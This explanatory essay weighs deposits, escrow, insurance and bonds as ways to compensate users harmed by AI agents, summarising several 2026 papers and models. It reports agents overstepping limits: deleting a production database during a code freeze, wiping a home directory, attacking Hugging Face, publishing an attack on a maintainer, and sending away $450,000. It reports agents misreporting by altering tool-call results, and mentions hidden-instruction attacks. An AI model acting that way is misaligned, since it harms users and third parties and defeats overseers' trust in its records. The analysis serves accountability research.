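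Dilution avoids the legal and technical difficulties of locking up deposits. In the model of Karakostas and colleagues, it can also make honest voting an equilibrium when applied to double votes. But the new coins that reward compliant validators reduce the value of everyone else's coins, including those of holders who never vote. With slashing, the cost falls on the validators, who can't use their deposits for anything else and may lose them through a mistake during maintenance.

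## Deposits, escrow and insurance for AI agents

Ethereum can punish a validator automatically because two contradictory signatures prove the breach. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files leaves no such proof, and it has no deposit to lose. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive promised a refund, but only as a goodwill gesture. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a firm that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, and it might need the provider's logs to prove its case.

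Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for money to be set aside in advance and paid out under fixed rules. So far they exist only as prototypes, specifications and simulations.

### A promise backed by a reserve

In verifiable agent insurance, an agent's provider backs a specific promise with its own money, for example that its email assistant will write only to people on a certain list.

1. The provider registers the promise in a smart contract on a public ledger, with a payout of 0.1 ETH per claim and a reserve of 1 ETH. The contract stores hashes of the rule and the list, so the provider can't change either later.
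2. During each session, software around the model records every tool call, such as sending an email, and every permission the user gives. After each record it sends the user a signed hash of everything recorded so far. It also puts hashes on the ledger from time to time.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a bond. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH for the claim.
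4. The provider has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, which checks them against the hashes and runs the rule on them.
5. If the verifier finds a breach, the contract pays the user 0.1 ETH and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider gets the bond, and the 0.1 ETH goes back into the reserve.

The user also wins if the provider sends nothing or sends records that don't match the hashes, so a provider gains nothing by destroying evidence. The agent must have no access to the recording software, because its account may be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

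The scheme still depends on a provider that installs the recording software correctly and a verifier that follows the rules. A provider could also pose as a user, make its agent break the promise and claim the reserve before real customers do. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues reply that this works only once and that the provider would lose its reputation, but that is a weak deterrent if the provider can start again under another name.

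The prototype runs on the main network of Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. The researchers filed 16 test challenges there, and recording a session cost less than one cent.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

To measure how many breaches such rules can catch, the researchers ran them on recorded sessions from three benchmarks for AI agents. They then changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record more, for example by giving the agent a tool for requesting permission in a fixed format.

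| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with existing records | Caught with added records | False alarms with added records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo (attacks through hidden instructions)** | 427 | 93% | – | 16 of 194 |
| **τ³-bench (customer service)** | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| **ClawsBench (office work)** | 8 | 38% | 38% | 5 of 51 |
| **All** | 709 | 64% | 80% | 22 of 298 |

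The totals in the last row use AgentDojo's existing records. That benchmark strongly affects the totals because it supplied 60% of the violations. Its attackers want the agent to do things like send money to a stranger, which a list of permitted recipients easily catches. In customer service, a breach often depends on whether the customer agreed to a change, and the agents usually recorded that agreement only in the conversation.

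The labels are also uncertain. Three language models decided by majority vote which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained violations. They agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled τ³-bench runs and 24 of 30 sampled ClawsBench runs.

In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message. The rule flagged the email because her address wasn't on the list. A user could do the same on purpose and collect the payout. If 7.4% of sessions produced a false alarm and users claimed every time, a reserve of ten payouts would run out after about 135 sessions, even with no real breaches.

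Agents can make some promises that no program can verify. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues reviewed nine real incidents, including one in which an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Their rules can't determine whether a text is defamatory. In another incident, an agent ran a command that deleted the contents of a user's home directory. A rule can require the user to approve the exact command, but it can't determine which files the command will delete.

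### Insuring money that an agent handles

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which distinguishes two kinds of job. If an agent only produces something, such as a report, escrow is enough. A third party holds the fee and releases it once an evaluator accepts the work. If the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can judge the result, refunding the fee won't cover the loss of that money. An underwriter can then insure the money for a premium, and may require collateral from the provider.

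In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and requires $1 in collateral. If the agent loses the $10, the user gets back both the fee and the $10, with $1 of the latter from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even if one exchange in 45 fails. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel or go ahead without insurance.

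Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. In one test, the underwriter knew each job's true failure probability and charged exactly its expected loss. Users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished 1,412 in debt. The paper concludes that underwriters must charge more than the expected loss, but premiums set at the expected loss break even on average. The debt was therefore probably bad luck, and it shows that an underwriter needs capital to survive a bad run. When the underwriter doubled its premiums, the share of users who chose insurance fell from 45% to 13%, and users' losses fell by 24% instead of 61%. Both reductions leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate the benefit.

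The simulation doesn't use real failure rates, and Hua, Peng and colleagues consider estimating them the main obstacle. Car insurers have years of accident records, but an agent's provider can replace the underlying model overnight, so the agent's past failures may not predict its future ones.

### Repair before compensation

Damage to a database is harder for an underwriter to value than a lost $10. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes repairing what can be repaired before paying compensation for the rest. Before an agent acts, its operator locks up a bond and specifies what the agent may touch, how to undo damage, how to calculate compensation and the maximum payout. If the agent deletes too many database rows, the system restores a backup, and the bond then pays for any rows still missing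 and for the downtime.

The scheme, called Recourse, excludes leaks of private data, irreversible transfers and physical damage, because nobody can undo them or reliably limit the loss in advance.

When the evidence is clear enough, Recourse accepts a claim unless someone disputes it within a set period. A challenger must post a bond and loses it if the claim proves valid. If both sides post equal bonds and checking costs 20% of a bond, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is at least 60% likely to be false. Small claims may therefore attract no challengers. When the researchers simulated inflated claims that nobody disputed, losses were five times as high as in the normal case.

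In the main simulations, Recourse roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with a system that only authorised actions and repaired damage. In one comparison, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Compensation accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from harmful actions the agent did not take under Recourse. Ordinary escrow run by a central company performed equally well with the same payout rule. The public ledger therefore doesn't increase compensation, but it may help if the parties don't trust any company to hold the money.

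Bindschaedler and colleagues put the contracts on a public test network and connected them to databases and code repositories on their own machine. They have not tested Recourse with real collateral or real disputes.

### Cheating and returning under a new name

Reputation might reduce the need for deposits. Two proposed standards for applications on Ethereum would help agents build a reputation. ERC-8004, from August 2025, defines public registries for agents' identities, for feedback from their clients, and for proofs or attestations about their work. Each marketplace decides how to turn the feedback into a score. ERC-8183, from February 2026, defines an escrow for jobs. The client pays in, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back.

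Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, list ERC-8183 as a draft and give no figures on the use of either standard. They point out that an ERC-8004 identity needn't lead to an identifiable person or company, so an owner can abandon an agent with bad ratings and register a new one. Their model shows how this weakens reputation. It uses these quantities:

- *v* is the value that customers entrust to the agent in each period, which rises with its reputation.
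- *f* is the agent's fee, as a share of *v*.
- *θ* is the share of *v* that the agent could steal.
- *κ*_S is the deposit, as a share of *v*, which the agent loses if it steals.
- *a* is the cost of tying up one unit of deposit for one period.
- *β* is the weight the agent gives to income one period later.

An agent that ignores the future earns (*f* − *aκ*_S)*v* by working honestly and (*θ* − *κ*_S)*v* by stealing. Honesty pays at least as well when

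*κ*_S ≥ (*θ* − *f*)/(1 − *a*)

The deposit must be 66% of the value entrusted to the agent when *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06 and *a* = 0.03, which are values from the paper's simulations.

Now suppose the agent does care about the future. If it stays honest, it keeps handling *v* in every period. If it steals, it can return free of charge under a new identity, but customers entrust only *v*_r to it. With a deposit below 66%, it then gains by stealing again, because it can return to the same position each time. Honesty pays at least as well when

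(*f* − *aκ*_S)*v*/(1 − *β*) ≥ (*θ* − *κ*_S)*v* + *β*(*θ* − *κ*_S)*v*_r/(1 − *β*)

The left side adds up the income from honest work. The right side is the first theft plus all the later ones. Writing *w* for 1 − *β* + *βv*_r/*v*, the condition becomes

*κ*_S ≥ (*θw* − *f*)/(*w* − *a*)

This is the paper's condition for reputations that change very slowly, with the cost of a new identity set to zero.

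| Share of its old business that a new identity gets | Deposit if *β* = 0.9 | Deposit if *β* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 14% | 0% |
| **1%** | 21% | 0% |
| **10%** | 46% | 36% |
| **50%** | 63% | 62% |
| **All** | 66% | 66% |

A more patient agent needs no deposit if theft would end its business. But if the agent can quickly win back half of that business under a new identity, patience makes almost no difference to whether it needs a deposit.

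A fee for new identities helps deter theft only if the thief wants to return. Gatta and colleagues set the cost of re-entry at 0.05 and give newcomers 1% of the business of an agent with a perfect record. With *v* = 1 and *β* = 0.9, a deposit of 8% is enough. But they assume that every thief pays the re-entry cost. A thief who left for good would save the 0.05 and give up very little future income, so the deposit would have to be 14%, as in the first row.

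A good reputation can also make theft more tempting, because customers entrust more money to the agent. When *β* is 0.9, the agent's future fees are worth 0.6*v*, but it can steal 0.7*v* at once, so without a deposit, the gain from stealing grows with its reputation. When *β* is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2*v*, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to stay honest.

The model also assumes that every thief loses its deposit. If only half did, and thieves won back all their old business under new identities, the deposit would have to be 136% of the value entrusted, and customers would do better to entrust less.

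### The owner's deposit and the model's behaviour

These calculations assume that the agent is motivated by money. A language model owns nothing, so any deposit comes from its provider or operator, who chooses the model, its tools and its permissions. Suppose a provider pays 0.1 ETH per breach, and a safeguard would reduce breaches from 2% of sessions to 1%. The safeguard would save the provider 0.001 ETH per session on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. Some failures will remain, just as fining a supplier doesn't prevent every lorry breakdown.

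It is an open question whether a language model behaves differently when its owner has a deposit at stake. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested whether their rules could detect breaches, not whether a deposit prevented them. The simulations of the Agentic Risk Standard and Recourse contain no language models that could respond to a deposit. A model can take a deposit into account only if it has been told about it, and even then it may misread an instruction or obey a hidden command in an email. In earlier experiments, language models cooperated more under enforceable contracts, but those contracts changed the points that researchers had told the models to maximise.

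An experiment could test whether a deposit changes a model's behavior by giving the model the same tasks, tools and written rules with and without a stated deposit. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is safer to treat the deposit as an incentive for the owner and a source of compensation for the user. These two purposes can require different amounts. Once a provider has bought every safeguard worth having, a larger deposit prevents no more accidents, but it may still be needed to cover the user's loss.

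### Losses larger than the deposit

Large deposits are expensive for honest agents. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent that handles $10,000 per period earns $600 in fees, and a deposit of 63% would cost it about $190 of that. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a larger deposit never leads an honest agent to put more effort into quality and may lead it to put in less, because extra business is less profitable. Paying interest on deposits would reduce both problems.

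Small deposits run out when many agents fail together. A faulty update could make every copy of an email assistant break the same promise on the same day. The reserve of 1 ETH would cover the first ten claims, and the rest would have to wait until somebody added money. In Recourse, Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a bond of ten times the maximum payout, which covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen.

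The loss from a single mistake can also exceed any likely payout. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all its tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A rule limiting payments could have identified the breach, but a payout of 0.1 ETH would have covered less than a thousandth of the loss. A wallet that refused any payment above $1,000 would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and a $1,000 deposit would then have covered a single wrongful payment.

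Verifiable agent insurance also pays only the user registered for the session. Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that attacked it, so it would have had no claim.
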